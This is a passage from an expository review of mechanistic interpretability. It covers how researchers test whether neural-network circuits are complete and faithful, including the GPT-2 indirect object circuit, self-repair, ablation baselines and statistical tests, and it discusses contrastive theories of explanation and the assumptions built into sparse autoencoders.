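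The Dallas diagram has only a handful of parts. Whether a small part of a network can produce an answer by itself is a separate question, which researchers can study without interpreting anything. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied this question in ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using up to 5,000 short Wikipedia passages.

A circuit trace can treat each small operation in the model as a connection in a graph. One connection might be what a single attention head copies from one token to another, or what an MLP block adds at one position. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million such connections for a text of 100 tokens.

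Their method starts from the final prediction and works backwards. At each step, it adds the connection that makes up the largest share of what flows into its node, until the subgraph reaches a chosen size. They then run the model with every other connection set to zero and compare the two sets of predictions. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities for each token:

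distance = ½ × sum over all tokens of |original probability − subgraph's probability|

It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

A subgraph with about 0.1% of the connections (about 5,000 in the 100-token example) was enough to recover the model's most likely next token. With about 1% (about 50,000), it recovered the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Going beyond that took roughly ten times as many connections (about 500,000).

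How much of the network an explanation must cover therefore depends heavily on what it is meant to explain. A very small part may be enough to explain why the model's top answer is "Austin", but an explanation that also accounts for how much probability the model gave "Austin", and which other answers it gave some probability, has to cover far more. The smallest useful subgraphs also overlapped a great deal between unrelated passages and consisted mainly of connections in early layers, so much of what they contain may be general processing rather than the reason for a particular answer.

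Predictions of rare words required larger subgraphs. So did predictions the model was less certain about, although this correlation was weak, averaging 0.22 across the models. Short factual prompts with a confident answer may therefore be among the easier cases to explain with a small circuit.

These percentages depend on the search method. Kervadec and colleagues choose connections by the size of what they carry, not by testing their effects, so a better search might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. Setting the other connections to zero can also put the model into a state it would never reach in normal use. The connections have no labels, so someone who found the right 5,000 would still need to work out what each one does.

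## How can an interpreter tell that a circuit is incomplete?

A small part of a network can reproduce the whole network's answer even when other parts also contribute to it, so matching answers can't show that a circuit is complete. Researchers developed several stricter tests using one circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

### The indirect object circuit

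In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of the last clause. They measured the model's performance by the difference between the right name's logit and the other name's, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

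A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit follows this rule with seven classes of head:

- Duplicate token heads look back from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads do the same job with the help of previous token heads.
- S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the attention of other heads away from "John".
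- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads make the name they attend to less likely.
- Backup name mover heads copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the model's output. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output along a chosen path with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for the heads where this changed the logit difference most.

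The circuit contains 26 attention heads and no MLP blocks. The model could not do the task at all without the MLP blocks after the first layer, so the circuit omits something essential. The scores below don't reflect this omission because every test left the MLP blocks running, and a test can only reveal omissions among the parts it switches off.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the whole model *M*, and *F*(*C*) that of circuit *C* with all other heads knocked out. Knocking out a head replaces its output with its average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, and this choice of average affects the scores.

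Faithfulness asks whether |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this should be small:

|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

*C*∖*K* is the circuit without the components in *K*, and *M*∖*K* is the model without them. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and answers correctly if either of them works. A circuit *C* that consists of only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if *K* is all of *C*, then *C*∖*K* is empty and fails, while *M*∖*K* still has the other sub-circuit and succeeds. The large gap between their results shows that *C* leaves out half of the mechanism.

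A circuit is minimal if each component affects the circuit's performance once some suitable set of other components has been removed. This allows for redundancy, since a part of one sub-circuit may matter only after the other is gone. Every head in the circuit met this condition, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many for a completeness test to cover. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets one component at a time, choosing each to make the gap as large as possible. This search found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation, so the test showed that the circuit was incomplete but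 didn't identify what was missing.

A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Its faithfulness score therefore gave no sign that it was incomplete. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was. But when the knockouts were chosen by a targeted search, both circuits did about equally badly.

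### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers added the eight strongest to the circuit. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work without them.

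After an ablation removes a component, other components sometimes take over its role, which researchers call self-repair. This makes ablation results ambiguous. If removing a component does little harm, the component may be unimportant, or others may have compensated for it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover in GPT-2 small. They calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference, before and after removing the three name movers:

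| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The model's logit difference on the test sentences fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The documented backup heads' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so the documented backups supplied only about half of the compensation.

Gong and colleagues also proved that testing components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. A simplified version of their example is:

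output = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it has been removed, and *b* is defined the same way for the backup. The backup affects the output only when *q* is 0. When *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever *b* is, so removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, just as it would for a component with no connection to the output.

Conditional co-ablation looks for backup heads by ablating each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed. It then ranks the heads by how much their effect on the model's predictions grew when the main heads were removed. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But on average, only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight.

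Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness by removing the three name movers from both the whole model and the circuit and comparing how much performance each lost. A complete circuit would lose the same amount as the model and score zero.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.474 |
| Primary circuit plus 8 random heads | 0.499 |
| Documented circuit | 0.300 |
| Primary circuit plus the top 8 heads by growth in effect | 0.236 |
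| Primary circuit plus the top 8 heads by effect after removal | 0.181 |

This test is much narrower than the original completeness condition because it checks one choice of *K* instead of every subset. A low score also doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads. The best score came from a comparison method that used only each head's effect after the name movers were removed. Its eight heads included only one documented backup, and removing them matched the effect of removing the real backups less closely than removing the heads chosen by growth did.

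The method also relies on someone having already identified the main heads. When Gong and colleagues added four unrelated heads to the three name movers, the 94% figure fell to 74%. Outside this circuit, they had no documented backups to check against. Across four kinds of mechanism, their ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

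### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how larger models learn a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt might give a dozen sentences, with complaints labelled "bar" and pleasant remarks labelled "foo", followed by a new sentence for the model to label.

In this account, heads in the middle layers record each example's class at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads attend to labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence, and copy them. "Brake" heads make the last label less likely, which keeps the model from favouring recent examples.

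They tested this circuit in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. At the end of the prompt, they left the heads they had named unchanged and replaced every other head's output with its output on a different prompt that had the same pair of labels. They then measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

With 79 heads kept, the margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 for labels such as "foo" and "bar", and from 1.14 to 0.67 for rarer ones such as "zorp". The circuit kept 49% and 59% of the margin, which Gao and Gao summarise as about 60%. A random set of about the same size had much lower margins, −0.10 and 0.16.

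Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. On the original two kinds of label, the resulting circuit of 189 heads had margins more than double the intact model's (0.89 and 1.26 higher). The margins were higher because the circuit leaves out heads in the later layers that, on balance, lower the model's confidence in the right label.

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that removing the unnamed heads there no longer lowers the margin. Removing unnamed heads in the earlier layers still lowers it slightly. Wang and colleagues use a different standard, under which any departure from the model's performance counts against a circuit. By that standard, the larger circuit is less faithful than the smaller one, which missed the model's margins by only 0.28 and 0.47. The 189 heads may explain how the model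 finds the right label, but they don't explain why it isn't more confident.

The test also covers only the end of the prompt. The model runs as usual at every earlier position, so the result doesn't depend on whether the circuit includes all the heads that record the examples. Gao and Gao used other experiments to study that stage.

Gao and Gao found another gap by following a single quantity through the network. The readers work mainly when some label has appeared more than once, and one direction in the residual stream signals this. The value along that direction is about 18 when labels repeat and about −21 when they don't. Removing the sixteen heads that detect repeats lowered it from 18.3 to −0.3, about half of the way to −21. Gao and Gao can measure the half that remains, but they don't know where it comes from.

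### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups in a different task. A model should predict a person, such as an engineer, after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing, such as a storm, after "The bridge was flooded by the". They searched four models, including GPT-2 small, for the connections that carry this distinction.

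To test a circuit, they ran the model on the "flooded" sentence but gave the circuit's connections their activations from the "inspected" sentence. They defined faithfulness as the share of the gap between the model's responses to the two sentences that this swap closed. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Removing the 20 most important connections cut faithfulness to below 10% in every model, and no other set of 20 they tried reduced it by a comparable amount.

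They then deleted the entire circuit and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The best they found had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement reached 0.06.

Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup could still exist, either spread over many more connections or detectable only with different data or a different measure. Their test of the replacements might also have missed a backup that becomes active only when the main circuit stops sending a signal. The deleted circuit still ran on activations from the "flooded" sentence, so it kept sending a signal for the wrong answer. GPT-2 small may have backups for copying names but none for this task, or the two studies may have reached different results because they removed components differently.

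### Testing what the parts are said to do

Ablating parts of a circuit tests whether it includes the right components, but not whether the interpreter has described them correctly. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests both. The interpreter states what each component computes and which aspects of the input it depends on, then replaces each component's activation with its value on another input, chosen so that the network should perform as well as before if the explanation is right.

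One explanation of the four-input network from the first section is that neuron A is on when the first two inputs are on, and neuron B doesn't matter. On the input 1101, this explanation lets us replace neuron A's value with its value on 1111, where the first two inputs are also on, and neuron B's value with its value on any of the sixteen inputs. But neuron A is zero on 1111, so the answer usually changes from yes to no. Averaged over all the permitted replacements, the scrubbed network agrees with the original 81% of the time.

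Scrubbing reveals that the description of neuron A is wrong. Ablation did not reveal this error, because setting neuron B to zero left fifteen of the sixteen answers unchanged. In a better explanation, neuron A is on when the first two inputs are on and the last two are not both on, and neuron B is on when the last two are on and the first two are both off. With this explanation, every permitted replacement leaves the answer unchanged.

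Scrubbing can also detect a second sub-circuit that is active all the time. If the explanation mentions only one of two identical sub-circuits, we can replace the other sub-circuit's output with its output on a random input, and the model will sometimes output yes when the right answer is no. A dormant backup is harder to detect because it is dormant on the other inputs too, so replacing its activations changes nothing.

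Very vague explanations always pass scrubbing. If an interpreter claims only that every component depends on every detail of the input, scrubbing cannot replace anything, so the network runs unchanged. Scrubbing can therefore show that an explanation wrongly treats something as irrelevant, but not that the explanation is too vague.

### Statistical tests

A circuit's score is easier to interpret when there is something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed statistical tests and applied them to six circuits that had already been described. Two came from transformers whose weights had been compiled from a program, so the right circuit was known. The other four, including the indirect object circuit, came from trained models.

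One equivalence test checks whether a circuit outperforms the full model on about half of random inputs, with anything between 40% and 60% counting as a pass. A circuit that consistently does worse than the model fails, and so does one that consistently does better because it omits components that hold back the model's performance. But the test measures only how often the circuit does better, not by how much, so a circuit with large errors can pass if they go in each direction about equally often.

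The independence test is a more direct check for omissions. The interpreter removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance still varies with the original model's across inputs. If it does, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit, though the test doesn't show where.

The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. It repeatedly adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of that path's connections and records the effect, to measure how much difference an irrelevant connection typically makes. If removing one of the circuit's own connections makes no more difference than that, the connection is probably unnecessary. The test can't show whether the circuit is missing anything.

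The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the other four, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the indirect object circuit's connections made little difference to its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in this circuit mattered, but they tested heads instead of connections and allowed other heads to be removed first.

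Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence of a problem. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss real problems.

They also compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so a circuit can be far better than chance and still be incomplete. Another control is to run the same discovery method on a network with randomised weights and check whether it also finds a convincing circuit there.

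### Trying different inputs

A circuit can pass every test on one set of sentences and still lack parts that the model needs for others. The indirect object circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The prediction was right, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original explanation doesn't cover.

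Punzo and colleagues tested their circuits on sentences from another collection, with proper names as the possible answers. The full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits were right only 5% to 52% of the time. The models must have been using components that the circuits lacked.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3". The model learned the pattern and followed it on 86% of new sums. Removing six attention heads reduced that figure to zero, and the model went back to ordinary addition. Removing the same heads also hurt its performance on related tasks, such as shifting letters along the alphabet, but didn't reduce it to zero, so other heads must contribute to those tasks.

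Their original search had also missed some heads because it kept only those that changed the model's preference between the two answers by more than 2%. Three heads with effects between 1% and 2% turned out to contribute meaningfully to adding one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully satisfy the faithfulness and completeness criteria. They found it hard to meet these and the minimality criterion at once, since adding heads to make a circuit more complete can make it less minimal.

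## How does the question asked decide what is left out?

Whether an explanation leaves anything out depends partly on which behaviour the researcher wanted to explain. In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) centred a theory of explanation on this kind of dependence.

### Why this rather than that?

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a speaker can use the same words to ask different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but a poor answer to the first. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the speaker has in mind.

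A why-question also has a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that tissues need oxygen. Van Fraassen defines a why-question as a topic *P*, a contrast class *X* that includes *P*, and a relevance relation *R*. A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*", where *A* is a reason of the kind *R* specifies.

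A question that has an answer with one contrast class may have none with another. Paresis is a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in some of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if someone asks why he has paresis and the other members of his country club don't, and all of them have had untreated syphilis too, there is no answer.

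The four-input network from the first section outputs yes on 1101 and no on both 0101 and 1111. If someone asks why it outputs yes on 1101 but not on 0101, the reason is that the first input is on. If they ask why it outputs yes on 1101 but not on 1111, the reason is that the third input is off. Both questions are about the output on 1101, but the reason that answers one does not answer the other.

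In *Making a Difference*, another philosopher, Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), gives the example of a fire caused by both oxygen and a spark. Normally only the spark explains the fire. His "Difference Condition" helps to show why. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. If we compare the burning room with the same room an hour before the fire, the spark is a difference and the oxygen isn't. In a laboratory that normally keeps air out, the oxygen could be the difference.

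The first two inputs are on in both 1101 and 1111. This is a real cause of the network's yes on 1101, but it can't explain why the network answers no on 1111.

Van Fraassen borrows an example of a fatal road accident from Norwood Russell Hanson. A doctor gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a lawyer as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the corner. Van Fraassen argues that these answers can't be combined into one full explanation. The planner holds the state of the brakes fixed and considers what would have happened without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and considers better brakes. His claim seems slightly too strong, since an investigator could list both results, but each result comes from a different comparison.

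Lewis and Railton thought that a complete explanation exists even if nobody could state it, but van Fraassen denies this. A being who knew everything would have the information to answer any why-question, but that information would not be an explanation by itself. If the being had no particular interests, no why-question would arise for it. On this view, a list of a network's weights contains the material for many explanations but is not itself an explanation. Victor Gijsbers makes the more modest claim that the explanations people actually give cover only a limited set of contrasts.

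### Could anything explain anything?

The main objection to this theory is that it puts no limits on the relevance relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes an example from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, who invent a relation of "astral influence" between the time of a person's death and the positions of the planets. If any relation is allowed, the positions of the planets explain when the person died, and any true statement can explain any other.

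One reply is that accepted science restricts which relations count. Astral influence isn't part of modern science, so an answer that relies on it is not a scientific explanation. Kitcher and Salmon think this reply leaves van Fraassen with a dilemma. Either any relation counts, or the restrictions are strong enough to prevent that and he must accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe, which his philosophy of science rejects.

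The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists sometimes agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Appealing to accepted science doesn't help them resolve the disagreement. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem because they have no shared definition of a mechanistic description.

Philosophers who think explanation is entirely objective can still accept that people choose what to ask about and which contrast class to compare it with. They object to van Fraassen's account of the relevance relation because they disagree with him about whether people's interests also determine what counts as a correct answer once the question is fully specified.

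Interpretability researchers specify their questions partly by choosing the inputs, the baseline for ablations, the level of precision, and whether to study a model or the system around it. They often don't state these choices, but each one affects what an explanation can omit and still pass its tests.

### The choice of inputs

Which explanation of the four-input network is more accurate depends on how likely each input is. If all 16 cases are equally likely, "It answers yes when the first two inputs are on" is right 87.5% of the time (14 of 16 cases, failing on 1111 and 0011), and "It always answers no" is right 75% of the time. Now suppose that 1111 has probability 1/2 and the other fifteen cases have probability 1/30 each. The first explanation is then right only 14/30 of the time, or 46.7%, while the second is right 1/2 + 11/30 of the time, or 86.7%.

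In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described a related problem in BERT, an early transformer from Google. The sentences from one dataset that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple meaning, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different meaning for the same neuron. One reason was that each dataset covered only a narrow part of English, so the researchers recommended checking a neuron's apparent meaning on several datasets.

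Newer methods have the same difficulty. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that browses the web and sometimes chooses actions a page doesn't offer. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of activations, to predict these mistakes. The probe became much less accurate when they presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format. It had evidently relied partly on how the actions were laid out.

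Aghzal and colleagues also tried an existing sparse autoencoder. The features that best separated mistakes from valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the mistakes. They suggest that autoencoders trained on ordinary text may miss concepts that arise only when a model interacts with an environment.

### The choice of baseline

In an ablation, researchers have to replace a component's value with another one. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average value over a set of inputs. Resampling ablation uses the component's value on another input, often a similar one with a different correct answer.

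The choice of baseline can make a large difference even in the four-input network. Neuron B is 1 on the input 0011 and 0 on the other fifteen inputs, so its average is 1/16. The table shows how often the network keeps its original answer when each baseline replaces neuron B's value.

| Baseline | Value of neuron B | Agreement with the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 15/16 = 93.8% |
| Mean | 1/16 | 4/16 = 25% |
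| Resampling | its value on a random input | 229/256 = 89.5% |

Fixing neuron B at 1/16, a value it never takes in normal use, keeps the sum above zero for every input, so the network always outputs yes. Mean ablation therefore makes neuron B look essential, even though zero ablation suggests that it hardly matters.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. In the indirect object task, the right answer is always a name, so averaging over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, whereas zero ablation removes it. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the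 part that determines which name.

They also studied a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". A compiler had produced its weights from a program, so they knew its algorithm. One of its connections matters only because it carries information about each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling doesn't affect this information, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection has to be included.

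An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct but searched for it with three automatic methods based on resampling, and none of them fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on individual connections and compared the results with the resampling circuit instead. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues found that the 87% score Wang and colleagues had reported for the indirect object circuit depended on several details of the method:

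- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. With connections at specific word positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
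- Ignoring word positions, so that a component was either kept or ablated throughout the sentence, also lowered the score.
- Calculating the averages from more sentences raised it.

Some methods gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Miller and colleagues think researchers who had started with a different method might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm.

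Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83%, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 238%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on their circuit.

Scores for individual sentences also varied widely. The middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Because scores that are too high offset others that are too low, the circuit matches the model fairly well on average even though it doesn't on many individual sentences.

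Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. But often no method is clearly correct, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination of settings. Among more recent studies, Kervadec and colleagues used zero ablation and Gao and Gao used resampling, so their results are not directly comparable.

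### The choice of precision

Researchers also have to decide how closely an explanation should match the network, and a percentage can hide that decision. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an online thread, includes an example. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, a sparse autoencoder raises it to 3, and zero ablation would raise it to 13. The autoencoder recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, relative to zero ablation, but only 2/3, or 67%, relative to a simple predictor with a loss of 5.

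Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that researchers always interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision".

Vaintrob describes two silly extremes. At the coarse extreme, someone could claim to have explained a Llama model with 80 billion weights by counting which words tend to follow each sequence of two or three words. These counts account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and the Llama model, but they predict text worse than GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. At the fine extreme, an explanation would have to account for every bit of noise the network picked up in training.

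A principled point between these extremes is hard to find. An explanation of everything that lowers the loss on the training data would include separate mechanisms for memorising individual examples. Restricting it to what helps on new text would not exclude all of these mechanisms. If fans of an obscure story have posted the same quotation a few dozen times, it may appear in both the training text and the new text. Memorising the quotation then lowers the loss on both, although few people would want an explanation of the model to include the mechanism for doing so.

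Vaintrob proposes making the model slightly worse on purpose and testing the explanation on the result. A sampling procedure combines ordinary training steps with random noise to find weights close to the originals but with a chosen, higher loss. This should first remove mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify and contribute little, including most memorisation. Researchers could then report the loss at which their explanation holds. Vaintrob acknowledges that loss may not be the best measure of precision. Fine-tuning, for example, changes a model's loss in ways that are hard to predict.

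Readers of the post raised several objections:

- Some abilities might appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. If so, a weakened model could work differently from the original, and would not just be a rougher version of it.
- The procedure is supposed to keep the most general mechanisms, but generality may have no single ranking. One weakened model might have a few very general mechanisms and a few memorised ones, while another has many in between.
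- It is unclear why anyone should study the weakened model when they want to explain the original.

In reply to the last objection, the post's author said that weakening the model could remove small effects that interfere with an experiment, as physicists heat hydrogen gas to split its molecules into atoms. The author accepted that the comparison is imperfect. Different physical forces operate at very different temperatures, but the mechanisms in a network probably don't separate so cleanly, so weakening the model may only partly switch off the unwanted ones.

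*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, 2026) proposed a broader research programme that uses ideas from renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for describing a system at different scales. For example, physicists may group the atoms of a magnet into blocks, average over the details within each block, and adjust the description so that it still predicts the magnet's large-scale behaviour.

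The programme distinguishes two limits on detail. A network's "implicit cutoff" is the finest structure it has learned from its data, given its finite size and training. An "explicit cutoff" is the limit that an interpretability tool imposes, such as the number of features in a dictionary. A larger dictionary, for example, may replace one "scientist" feature with separate ones for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want a tool's explicit cutoff to be no finer than the network's implicit one. They also want a guarantee that the discarded details don't affect the behaviour being explained, or at least a warning when they might.

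This is mostly a plan for future work. Physicists can order details by distance or energy, but nobody has established a comparable scale for neural networks. The guarantees may also be hard to obtain, as Gross and colleagues found when they tried to limit the effect of structureless noise.

### The choice between model and system

An explanation of a language model normally takes the prompt as given. This works less well for an agent, a model that acts repeatedly through other software. The software might show the model a web page, carry out the action it chooses, and add the result to the next prompt along with a record of earlier actions. By the tenth step, much of the prompt may come from earlier steps. An accurate account of how the model responded at that step would not explain how a misleading sentence got into the prompt. The sentence might have come from a tool, the agent's memory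 or another agent.

Aghzal and colleagues found that even a single agent's mistakes are hard to explain from inside the model. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the software listed the available actions, and the researchers counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the used-car site CarMax, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop".

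A probe could predict hallucinations before the model wrote anything. Given one hallucinated and one valid action, it ranked the hallucinated one as riskier 80% of the time. Pushing the model's activations along a direction found by a later probe corrected up to 85% of hallucinations, but also turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. Someone could reduce the errors this way without knowing why they occur.

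The researchers looked for the cause of the hallucinations by strengthening and weakening many combinations of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks. The best combination corrected only 8.9% of the hallucinations, so the cause seems to be spread across many components.

The agent's history also made it hard to tell which part of the prompt mattered. When the researchers corrupted the current list of actions, the model's choice changed only if the list was the only source for it. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, so it could recover the choice from the record of its past actions. Someone who looked only at the current list would miss that second source.

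Circuit research usually relies on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, but such pairs are hard to make for an agent. Aghzal and colleagues tried removing the valid action that the model had chosen to see whether it would then hallucinate, but it did so only 38% of the time, and after a single step the two runs were too different to compare. "Why did the agent choose this action rather than a valid one?" is a clear question, but the researchers had no matched pair of runs on which to test an answer.

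## How do the interpreter's assumptions and interests shape the explanation?

Two researchers can agree on the inputs, the baseline and the level of precision and still explain the same network differently. They may divide it into different parts or want the explanation for different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations theory-laden, because which one is best depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with, and value-laden, because it also depends on what the interpreter wants to do. For example, an engineer who wants to slightly change a model's behaviour can accept a rougher explanation than one who has to guarantee that behaviour.

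### What a sparse autoencoder takes for granted

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes a theory of how networks store information, so its features don't come from the network alone, even though nobody gives it a list of concepts to look for. On this theory, each concept has its own direction, a greater strength along that direction means more of the concept, and only a few concepts are active at once. If a network stored information in another way, the autoencoder would still produce a list of sparse directions, because it can't produce anything else.

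The choice of autoencoder design adds further assumptions. If an autoencoder keeps only the two strongest features on each token, it drops a weak third one, even if that feature alone decides between two possible answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses this design assumes a feature's activation is rarely both small and important.

More data would not remove the need for such assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without some prior assumption about their structure. For example, if a cloud of points spreads evenly in every direction from its centre, any pair of perpendicular axes describes it equally well, so the person describing it has to choose the axes.

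In a 2024 update on their Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic acknowledged how much of their work depends on linearity. They wrote that most of it could adapt if some features needed several dimensions, such as a circle representing the days of the week. But they said "it's back to the drawing board" if representations don't behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this assumption with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If strength represented intensity, adding the same vector at greater strength should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt found a vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs in which each vector produced one behaviour on its own, but the two added together produced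 an unrelated third.

Hewitt's procedure searched for vectors with these odd properties, so the experiments don't show that the model ordinarily uses such directions. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined which directions count as natural, and sees no reason to think an autoencoder's are more natural than these. Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. The experiments are at least a reason not to assume that a label based on a feature's effect at one strength still holds at another.

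### Neurons or features?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a computer program. An engineer must work out which parts of memory hold which variables, and an interpreter must divide a network's activations into parts that can be understood separately. Olah calls these parts features but finds the word hard to define. Limiting features to properties that people can put into words would exclude anything people don't understand, but counting any function of the input would make an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats as much a feature as cars are.

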